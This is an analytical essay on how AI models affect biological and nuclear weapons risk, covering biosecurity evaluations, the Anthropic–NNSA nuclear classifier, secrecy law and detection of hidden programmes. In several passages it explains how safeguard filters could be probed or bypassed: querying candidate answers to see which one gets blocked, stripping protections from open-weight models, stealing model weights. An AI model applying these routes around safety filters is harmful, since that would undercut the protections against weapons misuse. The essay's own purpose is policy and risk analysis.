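In *Contemporary AI Foundation Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (2025), Roger Brent and Greg McKelvey argue that most safety assessments have been too reassuring because they assume that making a biological weapon takes tacit knowledge. They think people can put most of what a builder needs into words, and that models can therefore pass it on. They list the "elements of success" for such a project, from getting materials to carrying out procedures, and report that three models from 2024 could accurately guide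 a user through recovering live poliovirus from synthetic DNA. They also cite people who did difficult technical work without formal training, such as the Norwegian terrorist who made his own explosives in 2011.

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues the opposite in her article on the "de-skilling narrative", saying that assessments of AI overrate explicit knowledge. In her view, a high test score is evidence only of explicit knowledge, and a lack of it was never the main obstacle.

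The Norwegian case gives Brent and McKelvey's argument little support because it involved chemistry. After studying Aum Shinrikyo, Danzig thought chemistry was easier than biology to do from a recipe. Their poliovirus example is more relevant, but Brent and McKelvey judged the instructions by their accuracy, and nobody carried them out. Kathleen Vogel's interviews about the 2002 poliovirus synthesis suggest that even experienced people sometimes need more than accurate instructions.

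The virology test supports Brent and McKelvey better. Its questions are about practical laboratory problems, and SecureBio wrote them to be hard to answer by searching the internet. Experts get about a fifth of them right, so a model that gets 61% right evidently has many of the tips that people seldom write down. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley counts this as tacit knowledge, describing it as skill that people could express if a colleague noticed it. Because she uses the term so broadly, it hides models' real progress with this kind of knowledge. It is harder to see how a model with a better score could supply the skills that nobody can put into words.

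Much of the dispute depends on whom the model is helping. Beginners lack both manual laboratory skill and experience with particular organisms and methods, and the Active Site trial found little benefit for them. Trained biologists have the manual skill but lack experience with organisms or methods outside their own field, and the history of weapons programmes suggests that this gap used to delay teams by years. In Anthropic's rice exercise, general microbiologists with a model could match specialists at least in planning, and Anthropic's reviewers found that the model helped people more if they already knew more. Brent and McKelvey seem right to complain that tests neglect trained biologists. A trial in which competent biologists did unfamiliar but harmless laboratory work, half of them with a current model, would be better evidence about the danger than another trial with beginners.

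Automation could make the user's manual skill less important, because a robot would do the handling. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes a test in which GPT-6.2 Astra had to modify the DNA of three harmless organisms in a simulated laboratory and plan how to check its results. But a simulation contains only the problems its designers thought of, and it is likely to leave out problems such as contamination and dying cultures, which troubled even the state programmes. Another OpenAI test measures judgement by having the model predict which hypotheses an experiment will support. It uses 21 results that seven academics had not yet shared publicly.

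### Why nuclear tests need government secrets

A company that wants to test a model's knowledge of biology can hire virologists to write the questions and mark the answers. It cannot do the same for nuclear weapons design, because the correct answers to many of the important questions are Restricted Data. A physicist without a clearance could check the general physics but not whether a particular design would work. The three physicists at Livermore had the same problem in 1967, when only the laboratory's cleared staff could judge their bomb design.

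Publishing the results is about as hard as getting them. If a laboratory announced that a model had answered eight of ten design questions correctly and released the transcripts, readers would learn eight secrets. Even from a list of the model's mistakes, people could learn which approaches to drop. Reviewers at Los Alamos realised in 1946 that marking sentences for removal from the Pennsylvania scientists' book would confirm that they were accurate.

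OpenAI ran its own tests of AI models' nuclear knowledge around the start of 2025, using only unclassified questions. It acknowledged that it could not fully assess some critical steps in making a weapon without classified information, and that a proper evaluation would need the Department of Energy's help.

Anthropic approached the government and in April 2024 began working with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy that looks after American nuclear weapons. NNSA staff spent a year testing, in a secure environment, whether Claude would reveal dangerous information. Neither Anthropic nor the NNSA has published the findings.

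### The nuclear filter

The NNSA and Anthropic did publish an account of what they built next. The NNSA gave Anthropic a list of signs that a conversation might be about developing a nuclear weapon rather than about energy, medicine or policy. Officials wrote the list at a classification level that allowed them to share it. Anthropic used it to build a classifier, a smaller AI system that labels conversations much as a spam filter labels email.

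Secrecy again made testing difficult, because the NNSA could not share its secrets and Anthropic did not want to share its users' conversations. Anthropic instead generated hundreds of artificial prompts from examples that the NNSA supplied, and the NNSA checked the labels. The classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts, flagged none of the harmless ones, and labelled 96.2% of all the prompts correctly.

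The absence of false alarms in the test is weak evidence that the filter would raise few in real use. Those percentages imply that nearly three quarters of the prompts were harmful. If there were 300 in all, about 80 were harmless, and a filter that wrongly flags 1% of harmless conversations would still have about a 45% chance of flagging none of them. In real use, nearly every conversation about nuclear matters is harmless. Suppose 10,000 people discuss the subject and ten of them want help with a weapon. A filter that catches 95% of attempts and wrongly flags 1% of harmless conversations would flag nine or ten of those ten people, along with about 100 of the others.

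When Anthropic ran the classifier on part of its real traffic, it flagged some conversations that were only about recent events in the Middle East. A later step, which summarises several flagged conversations together, identified them as harmless. The classifier also caught prompts from Anthropic's own testers, who didn't know it was running. That is encouraging, but those testers asked deliberately alarming questions, and a careful engineer from a state programme would probably ask less alarming ones.

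These numbers measure how well the filter recognises a subject, not uplift. A filter could recognise the subject perfectly whether the model behind it contained a great deal of useful information about bombs or none.

### How OpenAI reclassified nuclear risk

OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework, its policy for dangerous capabilities, in December 2023. The company promised to track chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats as a single category, with levels of risk that would trigger protections. In the April 2025 revision, OpenAI continued to track biological and chemical capability this way, but moved nuclear and radiological capability to a list of "research categories", which it studies without the same formal thresholds.

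In its 2026 governance framework, OpenAI attributed the difference to the classification of the necessary information and the physical barriers to building a weapon. The past eighty years suggest that the physical barriers have been the main obstacle to the spread of nuclear weapons. Classification is a much weaker reason for confidence. It keeps some details out of a model's training data, but the Livermore trial suggests that able people could work out a plausible design without them, and a model might help them do it. Classification also prevents OpenAI from finding out whether its model can provide that help.

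Under the 2025 revision, OpenAI tracks a capability only if, among other conditions, it can measure it. It cannot measure nuclear capability properly without secrets that the government controls. A risk can therefore get less formal attention partly because it is hard to test, and readers of the published cards may take its absence as a sign that the risk is low.

Governments would probably keep the results of a serious test of an AI model's help with nuclear weapons secret, whether the model turned out to be dangerous or useless. If silence is about equally likely in either case, the lack of published nuclear results is little evidence either way about whether models provide uplift. Companies publish more about biology because they are able to, so the many published biological results do not show that models help most in that field.

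The little indirect evidence suggests that models give some uplift with the physics. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the models solved two open problems in the physics of black holes during testing. Such models could probably give some help with the unclassified physics and engineering that three new physics PhDs taught themselves in the 1960s. The NNSA's decision to build a filter suggests that its staff thought the risk worth some effort, though a filter is an easy precaution and they might have wanted one anyway. Tests of a model's answers cannot show how much help with physics would matter to a programme that still needed fissile material.

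### Vetted access to biology

Because of the tests in biology, the best models no longer give everyone the same help. When a classifier detects a restricted request to Fable 5, the app passes it to a less capable model and tells the user. Developers who connect to the model directly get a refusal and a reason, unless they have arranged a substitute model. Anthropic accepted that this would block legitimate work because it thought misuse in biology could be catastrophic.

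In August 2026 Anthropic reduced the number of biology blocks in Claude Fable 5 by about 85%, according to *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026). It continued to bar work that could serve both medicine and weapons, such as virology and toxicology. Researchers in those fields have to request further access, and organisations doing useful biomedical work can apply to use Mythos 5.2 through Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program. OpenAI has a specialised model for the life sciences, and its *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) includes a section on "trust-based access".

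A biologist's employer and purpose can now determine how much help he gets from AI models, which are among the most useful general tools in his profession. This is new in biology. The American government has vetted people who handle select agents, but nobody has screened the rest of the field, and anyone could read the same journals and buy the same instruments. The National Academies committee advised in 2004 against treating biology as secret, partly because the field was too large to screen. An AI company can avoid that difficulty because its users come to it and software can check every request.

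The resemblance to nuclear clearances is fairly superficial, though. A private company decides who is trustworthy by its own rules and can loosen them quickly, as it did in August for good commercial and scientific reasons. The company restricts its model's assistance, but the underlying papers stay public, and no equivalent of Restricted Data stops vetted users from publishing what they learned. Company checks also lack the investigators and criminal penalties that support a government clearance, and even those did not stop Klaus Fuchs from spying.

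Vetting also depends on the security of the model itself. Anthropic thinks that a highly capable state that made a determined attempt, for example by stealing the model's files, could have a significant chance of getting Mythos 5's biological abilities without the protections, although it has no sign that any state is making this a priority. A rival could also release an open-weight model with similar abilities, which anyone could download, run and alter, and vetting would then mainly restrict people who follow the rules.

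Powerful AI models are scarce for now because few companies can afford to train them, and their owners can watch how people use them. In those respects they are closer to fissile material than anything biology has had before. But unlike fissile material, they are not essential to making a weapon. The Soviet Union made tonnes of anthrax without them, and a skilled team that a company turned away could still do the work more slowly.

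## Whether nuclear secrecy can hold when AI reconstructs the information

If an AI model worked out a nuclear weapons secret from published physics, its output would be Restricted Data, which the US Atomic Energy Act already treats as secret. But Congress wrote the Act with people and documents in mind. To enforce it, officials have to recognise a secret when it appears and find someone they can order to keep it, and AI models make both harder.

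### How the Act could reach a model's output

*Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025), a legal paper on restricting AI research, notes that the 1954 Act added the design of atomic weapons to the definition of Restricted Data. The definition excludes declassified data.

Zhang and Henderson, who work on AI and law at Princeton University, consider what this means for AI companies. The Act makes it a crime, punishable by fines and prison, to communicate or receive Restricted Data with intent to injure the United States, or with reason to believe that someone will use the data to injure it. The Attorney General can also ask a court to stop anyone who is about to break the law. If the Secretary of Energy or the Nuclear Regulatory Commission suspects that a model is disclosing secrets, either can subpoena the developer and evaluate the model's outputs.

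Zhang and Henderson think the law could apply even to a model that had learned only from public documents. They rely on the government's argument in the *Progressive* case that a new combination of public ideas can be secret. If a journalist can create Restricted Data this way, so can a model, and Zhang and Henderson see a high chance of liability.

This is probably too confident. A model that repeats declassified facts is not communicating Restricted Data, and the appeal judges in the *Progressive* case doubted the government's argument. The argument is stronger for a synthesis that is both new and correct. Such a synthesis used to take a determined person a lot of work, whereas a model can attempt one for every user who asks. The government could act against Morland's article because a magazine was about to print it, but officials would not normally know what a model had produced in a private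 conversation.

### Reason to believe

AI companies do not intend to injure the United States, so a case against one would depend on what it had reason to believe. Zhang and Henderson point out that in 1979, once Judge Warren had accepted that the article could do harm, he seems to have assumed that the publisher had reason to believe it would. A developer that had published warnings would be in an even weaker position. In October 2024, Anthropic wrote that the industry was substantially closer to models that posed real risks in several fields, including nuclear weapons. A prosecutor could quote this against the company.

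There are good answers to this. The Act refers to data that "will be utilized" to injure the country, and a general warning that future models might be dangerous is much weaker than a belief about how a particular answer will be used. Warren was also deciding whether to delay an article, whereas prosecutors in a criminal trial would have to prove the company's state of mind beyond reasonable doubt. A company that had warned of the risk and then built a filter with the NNSA could fairly argue that it had tried to prevent the harm.

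If courts treated warnings as proof of guilt, developers would have a reason to stop testing for nuclear risks, or at least stop writing about them. The government would then lose one of its few sources of early information.

### Open-weight and hosted models

Most people use the leading models on computers run by the developer, who can block a dangerous answer before the user sees it. Zhang and Henderson therefore suggest that only the answer would be Restricted Data. But anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove its filters, so they argue that the model's files, or at least the part that holds the information, may be secret from the moment training put the information there.

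In principle, then, the law applies more broadly to open-weight models, but it is much harder to enforce against them. Developers cannot reliably find and remove the part of a model that holds a secret. After release, a court can order the developer to stop offering the files, but it cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded.

The US government has already shown how quickly it can act against a hosted model. According to the America First Policy Institute's *Expert Insights*, which relies on a reportedly leaked letter, the Commerce Secretary told Anthropic on 12 June 2026 that export controls barred it from giving foreigners, including its own foreign staff, access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic withdrew both models from everyone, which it could do only because their files were not public. The reported reason for the ban was that users could get around the protections on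 hacking, so the case did not involve nuclear secrets. Fable 5 was back in use by August.

It is also unclear what it means for a model to contain a secret. A model may have memorised a document, or it may know enough physics to work out the same result when asked. Zhang and Henderson raise this problem for AI systems that do research on their own, and leave open when their synthesis would become "born classified". If the ability to derive a secret were enough, every very capable model would be Restricted Data, but the law has never applied that standard to physicists. Nobody classified the training of the three physicists at Livermore, who needed clearances because of what they were going to write down.

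### Free speech and foreign developers

Warren's order was preliminary and came from a single trial court, so it binds no other judge, as Zhang and Henderson accept. American courts are especially suspicious of orders that stop publication in advance. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Warren distinguished his case by comparing the hydrogen bomb article to news of troop movements in wartime. A higher court might not accept that comparison for an AI model's answer.

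Courts have not settled how far free speech protects an AI company. A private answer to a paying customer is more like technical assistance than a magazine article, and governments have long restricted technical assistance. Releasing a model's files is closer to publishing, and some judges in the encryption disputes of the 1990s treated computer code as protected speech. The constitutional defence may therefore be strongest for open-weight models, which nobody can recall after release.

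Foreign developers are a bigger gap. An American judge cannot in practice stop a laboratory in China from releasing a model, and Americans could download it. When Anthropic restricted an earlier Mythos model because it was so good at finding software flaws, AI experts soon realised that other companies, some of them Chinese, had or would soon have models with similar abilities (Klare, 2026, *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*). If the same is true of weapons physics, the Act can restrain only some of the developers whose models could reconstruct secret weapons information.

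The Act may also override state laws. In 2024 California's governor vetoed a bill that would have made developers liable if their models helped cause mass deaths with nuclear or other weapons. Zhang and Henderson think federal law might have overridden the nuclear part, because the Act has no clause preserving the states' powers. A state could therefore lose its authority over nuclear information from AI even if the federal government never regulated that information itself.

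### How to filter a secret without knowing it

A developer that wanted to obey the law and block every answer containing Restricted Data would need a list of the secrets, which its staff may not see without clearances. It could ask an official whether a particular answer was secret, but a yes would confirm that the answer was right. Anthropic acknowledged the difficulty in an August 2025 statement, quoted in Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2025), that called these risks "challenging for a private company acting alone".

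Giving clearances to a few employees would not be enough. If a technical question had 16 plausible answers and cleared staff built a filter that blocked only the correct, secret one, a user could identify it by trying all 16 and seeing which was blocked. The more accurate such a filter is, the more it reveals. Users could also compare the model before and after an update, much as Wellerstein compared his two censored copies of the same guide.

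Officials can avoid confirming secrets by treating true and false statements alike. Norris Bradbury's advice in 1946 to say nothing about the Pennsylvania manuscript followed this logic, since silence reveals nothing only if officials also keep silent about mistakes. The filter that Anthropic built with the NNSA similarly checks the subject of a conversation, not whether an answer is correct, so people without clearances can build and run it. But if an answer gets through, the company still cannot tell whether it contained a secret.

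Removing sensitive documents from the training data helps with secrets that leaked, but not with those a model can derive. Another problem is that, for decades, officials have released redacted nuclear documents, choosing what to cut with human readers in mind. In a 2024 memorandum on AI, President Biden told agencies to reconsider how they declassify material, because AI had already extracted hidden information from redacted data.

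### What American agencies have done

The same memorandum contained the most detailed plan so far. The White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) gave the Department of Energy the lead on nuclear risks from AI and left most other testing to the Department of Commerce. The NNSA was to do the following:

- within 120 days, seek to develop the means to test models quickly, including with Restricted Data
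- within 180 days, complete first evaluations of a leading model, each within 30 days of receiving it, both as supplied and, where appropriate, after changes that might make it more capable

The department then had to report its findings to the President within 270 days, and every year after that, including whether anything was needed to prevent the disclosure of Restricted Data.

This was a sensible way to handle secrecy, because the model would be sent to the people who held the secrets. But companies took part voluntarily, and the public would not see the results. Every deadline also fell after Biden left office in January 2025.

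Those duties ended in June 2026, when President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which "rescinds and replaces" the Biden memorandum and its associated guidance. It is mainly about getting AI into military and intelligence work faster, and its public text does not require anyone to test models for nuclear risk. A classified annex was due within 90 days and might contain such a requirement.

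Testing may have continued after the duty ended. The Department of Energy's *AI*, an undated web page that appears to predate the change, describes the NNSA as leading the government's tests of advanced models for nuclear risks. The agency can keep working with willing companies without a presidential order. Its limited capacity may have restricted testing more than the lack of an order. According to *Modernizing National Emergency Response and Artificial Intelligence Security Infrastructure*, the federal Technology Modernization Fund supported an NNSA project that began in December 2025, partly because limited infrastructure prevented the agency from evaluating models rapidly. The project's $28.4 million also pays for wildfire monitoring and radiation emergency software. In June 2026 the NNSA (2026) opened a cloud computing system for Restricted Data with Amazon. This could make such tests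 easier, though the agency announced it as part of a general modernisation.

Other federal work on AI risks has concentrated on hacking. An executive order of 2 June 2026 set up secret tests of models' hacking abilities and a voluntary system for developers to submit models before release. Mayer Brown's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026) explains that the order expressly did not authorise compulsory licensing. The National Security Agency helps set the threshold and decides which models cross it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that no outside expert could catch a mistake.

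Zhang and Henderson had asked for a more open approach, with clear thresholds for when a model raises questions under the Atomic Energy Act. They also wanted a process that small developers could use, since private conversations with officials might work only for a handful of large companies. No agency is publicly known to have set such a threshold for nuclear information. The problem they foresaw has appeared elsewhere. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that in August the government kept its new rules for reviewing advanced models private, which annoyed smaller laboratories.

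A public threshold for nuclear information would be hard to write, though, because one precise enough to be useful would hint at which knowledge the government considers decisive. Officials could still publish the procedure, including whom to contact, how long a review takes and what happens to the model in the meantime, without revealing anything about weapons.

### The Asilomar principles of 2026

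In April 2026 more than 100 experts from universities, governments, civil society and AI companies met at Asilomar, where biologists had agreed in 1975 to limit their experiments. The organisers afterwards adopted and issued seven principles based on the discussions. Berke, Herzog and colleagues (2026), in *The Asilomar Principles for Governing AI Applications in Nuclear and Biological Security*, ask developers to assess new capabilities before release and to support stronger oversight as the risks grow. They also want AI systems that monitor nuclear and biological activity to avoid disclosing sensitive information. Other principles cover disinformation, attacks on facilities and human control over nuclear weapons.

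AI companies usually notice a new ability first, but nuclear weapons experts have to judge whether it is dangerous. *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly* (Herzog, Berke and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes a standing forum where both would decide which abilities need closer study or limits, instead of leaving each company to improvise its own restrictions.

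Such a forum could work for biology, where most of the relevant knowledge is public. For nuclear design, it would face the same obstacle as the companies. The experts who know the answers could not explain them to colleagues without clearances, and the organisers also want governance to include the whole world. A forum could agree on procedures and on subjects to avoid, but each nuclear-armed state would still make the technical judgements in secret.

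The 1975 meeting led to official guidelines within about a year. The 2026 principles set no specific limits and are not binding, though the organisers present them as the first statement of a longer process. Their most useful point may be that restricting access to a dangerous ability should go together with reducing the reasons to want it. Some states could have built a bomb and chose not to, which supports this.

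### Secrecy chosen by the discoverers

In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. Both companies had told the US government first and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They restricted access to the findings and did not publish their methods or say exactly when they made the discoveries. They are strengthening the protections on their models so that users cannot get help with similar attacks.

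This is close to secrecy at birth, but no law like the Atomic Energy Act required it. The discoverers decided for themselves whether to withhold each result, much as physicists did in 1940. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that Anthropic had announced another attack found by unreleased models earlier the same week, this time on newer encryption standards, and that independent cryptographers judged it impractical. Anthropic has published papers on that family of standards, so it does not keep all its cryptographic work secret.

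The US intelligence director responded by reminding the companies of their commitments under the White House Accord, so the choice was not purely private. Six companies, including these two, had signed the voluntary agreement in September (Hiscott and Hendrycks 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). If a model had instead produced a nuclear weapon design, the companies would have had much less choice. Employees who read the design might have been holding Restricted Data without a clearance, and they could not lawfully have decided for themselves what to publish.

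The obvious problem with this arrangement is that two companies found such weaknesses separately, so others can probably find them too. The companies themselves note that not all such laboratories are American. Suppose each other capable laboratory has a 20% chance of finding a given weakness within a year. With two such laboratories, the secret has a 64% chance of lasting the year, and with ten it has an 11% chance. IBM and the NSA kept differential cryptanalysis secret for about fifteen years when few outsiders were looking for it. A weakness that AI models can find is unlikely to stay secret that long.

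The companies also could not warn people without telling competitors that the weaknesses exist, that they are mathematical, and that the newer standards do not share them. Smyth thought that Hiroshima itself had taught other countries more than his report did, and announcing that a problem has a solution can likewise encourage people to look for it. But saying less makes the threat harder to judge. Caputo and colleagues describe a week of seemingly mixed warnings in which even security experts struggled to tell how serious it was. Outsiders still cannot check the companies' assurance that there is no immediate danger.

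Withholding the findings nevertheless seems reasonable, because this secret needs to last only until people have replaced the vulnerable systems. The two companies plan to finish replacing their own in the first half of 2027, though many other organisations will surely take longer. But nobody can issue a repair that stops a nuclear weapon design from working, so secrecy about it would have to hold against every capable model that anyone later builds.

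## Whether AI weakens the nuclear barriers of material, skill and detection

Someone with a correct weapon design still needs fissile material, precisely made parts, people who can assemble the weapon, and enough time to finish before anyone notices. If AI models make designs harder to keep secret, these other barriers matter more. AI also affects these barriers, though unevenly, and it helps a government with factories and laboratories much more than a small group without them. The most worrying possibility is that AI will help a government make fissile material in a small plant that others cannot find.

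Most of the evidence on whether AI weakens these barriers is expert opinion. Bajema and Zarka (2025), in *Revolution or Evolution?*, surveyed specialists for the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, with funding from the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, the Pentagon body behind Project BACUS. Between 20 and 42 people answered each question on nuclear weapons, most of them from the United States and allied countries. Shaw, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies*, interviewed 32 experts for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a Washington non-profit, and did not seek a consensus. Neither group tested what AI could do, and both published before the 2026 models.

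### Fissile material

No AI model can produce enriched uranium or plutonium. Bajema and Zarka conclude from this that AI will make work on nuclear weapons more efficient without making the bomb much more accessible. But producing the material also takes skill, so AI could lower the material barrier indirectly.

AI could help a government's engineers choose between methods, predict how a plant would behave and work out why machines keep failing. The experts Bajema and Zarka surveyed thought it might help improve and troubleshoot enrichment, but they expected complexity and a shortage of data to limit its usefulness. Several of Shaw and colleagues' interviewees were more worried, fearing that AI, together with advanced manufacturing, would make secret enrichment easier or speed up the search for new methods by ruling out dead ends. One pointed out that fuelling a large power reactor for a year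 takes many times more enrichment than making a single weapon, so a secret plant can be much smaller than a commercial one. The interviewees also stressed how hard it is to create and maintain a whole weapons enterprise.

The Manhattan Project's accounts give a rough idea of where AI help would be worth most. A model that did all the work of Los Alamos, the design laboratory, for free would have saved about 4% of the money, while one that made producing material 10% cheaper would have saved more than 8%. Costs have changed a great deal since then, particularly for enrichment, but modest help with production is probably still worth more to a new programme than complete help with design. This is a reason to worry less about leaked secrets and more about ordinary engineering advice.

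A small group could not realistically build and run such a plant, so it would have to steal the material or buy it from a thief. *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (2026), by the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies, reports that nuclear security experts consistently ranked theft of weapon-usable material among the worst outcomes. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Security Governance* (Lackner and Kara, 2025) describes workshops on the subject, funded by the Forum, where participants thought AI would help a thief mainly by gathering information and planning. Regulators and courts have published a great deal about civilian nuclear sites, but it is so scattered and technical that few outsiders could use it. A model can read all of it and may be able to infer some of what officials removed.

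Some participants doubted that the newest models add much, because older software can also sift through large amounts of data. A thief would still have to get past fences and armed guards. Lackner and Kara expect nuclear regulators and site operators to do most of the work of prevention, since users can remove the protections from an open-weight model. Regulators may have to publish less about these sites, which would make it harder for the public to hold them to account.

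By concentrating on theft, AI companies can discuss the security of buildings and materials with nuclear experts without needing access to weapon designs. This avoids much of the secrecy that makes other nuclear-risk tests difficult, but it doesn't address governments that make their own material.

### Precise parts

Allison and Herzog worry about AI combined with 3D printing and computer-controlled machine tools. A government that can make parts for an enrichment plant at home does not have to order them abroad, where export controls might stop the order or an intelligence agency might notice it. AI could help design the parts and could automate repetitive work in which people make mistakes. The machines also have many civilian uses, so owning them is little evidence that a government is building an enrichment plant.

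Montgomery thinks people exaggerate what 3D printing can do. Printers work slowly and have trouble with large parts, and people have to do skilled work by hand before and after printing. Engineers also know less about how printed metal will behave than about machined metal. Some of the necessary metal powders are already under export control, so an order for them could reveal a programme, as orders for certain aluminium tubes have in the past. He found no evidence that printing had yet made any weapon of mass destruction more likely to spread, and he expects it to help existing nuclear powers more than new ones. Bajema and Zarka's respondents similarly expected printing to help somewhat with the non-nuclear parts of a weapon but doubted it would be much use for the plutonium ones.

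Much of Montgomery's evidence on printing dates from 2015 to 2019, so some of the practical difficulties may have shrunk. His best argument holds however good the printers are. A building full of printed centrifuges gives off as much heat as one full of conventional centrifuges, and heat probably helped outsiders find North Korea's secret enrichment site at Kangson. Printing could therefore do more to hide the purchase of a plant than its operation.

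Better manufacturing would matter less to a small group. Lackner and Kara think such a group might be able to build a crude device from public information if it had the material. If so, it would gain little from more precise parts.

### An expert team

In Allison and Herzog's worst case, the leading AI models match entire weapons design teams within a few years. They think this could happen without companies intending it. Companies train general models to be good at mathematics, coding and science because customers will pay for those abilities, and the models gain some skill in weapons work as a by-product. Better simulation would also let a weapons programme replace some experiments, including ones that outsiders might detect.

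Montgomery replies to this kind of argument by dividing the spread of a technology into four stages. Users first get access to it, then learn to use it, then fit it into their existing work, and finally deal with other governments' responses. Programmes can fail at any stage. Complex technology is hard to learn because mistakes are easy to make and difficult to diagnose, and the instructions rarely include the tacit knowledge of the people who wrote them. A programme organised around one way of making fissile material may struggle to switch to another. Governments that look for short cuts tend to be the least able to use them. Montgomery's main example is A. Q. Khan's network, which sold centrifuge technology to states that then had great trouble making it work.

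Allison and Herzog answer that general-purpose AI will spread differently. It is already a common commercial product, so most states will have people who know how to use it. They compare this with Ukraine, where hobby drone racers became the core of the army's drone operations. They also argue that AI can pass on some of the tacit knowledge that earlier technology did not.

Their answer is convincing about learning to use AI, but less so about fitting it into a weapons programme. Ukraine's drone racers already had almost exactly the skill the army needed, whereas someone who is good at getting answers from an AI model may not know how to run a chemical plant. A model also cannot stop a ruler from interfering with his scientists, and Hymans thought such interference had ruined several programmes.

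The Khan network is also a doubtful guide to AI's effects. Its customers lacked an explanation of the designers' choices, and AI models are best at explaining things. A good adviser might have kept Pakistan from giving up its simpler centrifuge. Current models may not be good enough advisers to do this, since Anthropic found that Mythos 5 tended to prefer complicated designs when it planned biological work.

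Bajema and Zarka's respondents broadly agreed that AI is "an accelerator, not an equaliser". It most helps people who already have expertise and money, because they can recognise wrong answers and carry out correct ones. Many of the experts they interviewed said that someone who has to ask an AI model basic technical questions probably couldn't act on the answers. Bajema and Zarka add that AI specialists and nuclear engineers rarely work in the same organisation, so even a rich state may find it hard to bring them together.

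This conclusion is probably right for now, but one of the arguments for it has become weaker. Bajema and Zarka treat a lack of good data as the main limit on AI and note that the best nuclear data are secret. That seriously limits a specialised program that learns from thousands of examples, but is less of a limit for a general model that can reason from published physics, as three new PhDs did at Livermore in the 1960s. Bajema and Zarka say their assessment could change quickly if models mastered the basic laws of science or robots took over more of the manual work.

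The states with most to gain from AI are probably those with sound industry but few nuclear specialists. They could use it to fill particular gaps in expertise, and might need fewer people in total, which would leave fewer who could defect or talk. An established nuclear power has less to gain because it has already worked out its designs, and a country like Libya in the 1990s lacked the factories and technicians to act on good advice. A small group could also use AI to fill gaps, and might no longer have to recruit a physicist, but it would still lack fissile material.

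### Hiding a programme and finding it

Better engineering makes a programme easier to hide, even without better concealment, because a shorter programme leaves less time for discovery. If the chance of discovery is again 10% a year, cutting a programme from six years to four raises its chance of staying hidden from 53% to 66%. But if AI also doubled the annual chance of discovery to 20%, the four-year programme would have only a 41% chance of staying hidden. The overall effect therefore depends on whether AI helps the people hiding a programme more than the people looking for it.

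A government could use AI to run front companies that buy equipment, or to produce fake pictures and news stories to confuse investigators. Montgomery notes that a government can also use AI to analyse commercial satellite images and learn which kinds of building outsiders find most easily. Since monitors mainly watch for the production of material, AI is most useful to a secret programme if it makes production smaller or less conspicuous.

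By contrast, *Unleashing AI for Peace* (Pan and Cheng, 2025) collects examples of how AI can aid verification. The National Nuclear Security Administration has for years used it to look for secret production of fissile material, nuclear tests and illegal purchases. The IAEA hopes to use it to review its camera footage more quickly. Customs officers could use it to recognise controlled goods, and companies such as Toshiba already use it to check customers' names against export control lists.

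Two American government laboratories are also developing a system that looks for unusual patterns in the operating data of reprocessing plants. Measurement error at the largest plants can hide a theft from the accounts, but a change in how the plant was running might still reveal it. Like the accounts, the system would work only at plants that a state has declared.

The best hope for finding undeclared sites is to combine several kinds of weak evidence. One of Shaw and colleagues' interviewees suggested merging satellite data with trade records and other public information. Researchers have already done some of this by hand. In 2013 North Korea released a propaganda video showing the inside of a factory for missile launch vehicles. Jeffrey Lewis of the Middlebury Institute of International Studies and his team built a computer model of the building from its unusual windows, used defectors'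 accounts to narrow the search, and found two matching buildings in satellite images. Computers might in future do much of the searching, but Lewis's team had a video to start from, and a government that wants to hide an enrichment plant will not normally release a video of it.

The results of automated searches have been mixed. Montgomery cites one that looked for signs of nuclear proliferation in news articles and missed cases the researchers already knew about. The evidence can also be ambiguous. North Korea's purchase of aluminium tubes that suited centrifuges was a real sign of enrichment, but the tubes Iraq bought, which some American officials thought were for centrifuges, turned out to be for rockets. By then the US government had used them to argue for the 2003 invasion. Software that finds more suspicious purchases will find more of both kinds, and people will still have to tell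 them apart.

### A model of the race

Allison and Herzog built a mathematical model of this race. They give proliferators a score, P, for their ability to build a weapon without discovery, and give everyone looking for them a score, D. Their Relative Advantage Index is P minus D. It starts in 2025 at 20 − 50 = −30, so the detectors are well ahead.

The gap determines the chance that detectors find a secret programme:

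Chance of detection = 0.10 + 0.90 / (1 + e^(0.4 × gap))

The chance of detection is nearly 100% when the gap is strongly negative, because the exponential term is then close to zero, and falls towards 10% as the gap becomes strongly positive. Allison and Herzog include this minimum because a leak or a lucky find is always possible. An earlier equation in their article has the wrong sign, which would make detection more likely as proliferators pulled ahead. The version above fits their results.

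In the baseline case AI progress soon levels off, and proliferators' ability grows along an S-shaped curve:

P = 120 / (1 + 5e^(−0.23t))

Here t is the number of years since 2025, and 120 is a ceiling representing physical limits such as the supply of material. Detection improves in steps, by 5 points after three years and by 4 more after seven.

| Years from 2025 | Proliferators | Detectors | Gap | Chance of detection |
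|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 50 | −30 | Almost 100% |
| 5 | 46 | 55 | −9 | 97% |
| 6 | 53 | 55 | −2 | 71% |
| 7 | 60 | 59 | +1 | 46% |
| 8 | 67 | 59 | +8 | 14% |
| 10 | 80 | 59 | +21 | 10% |

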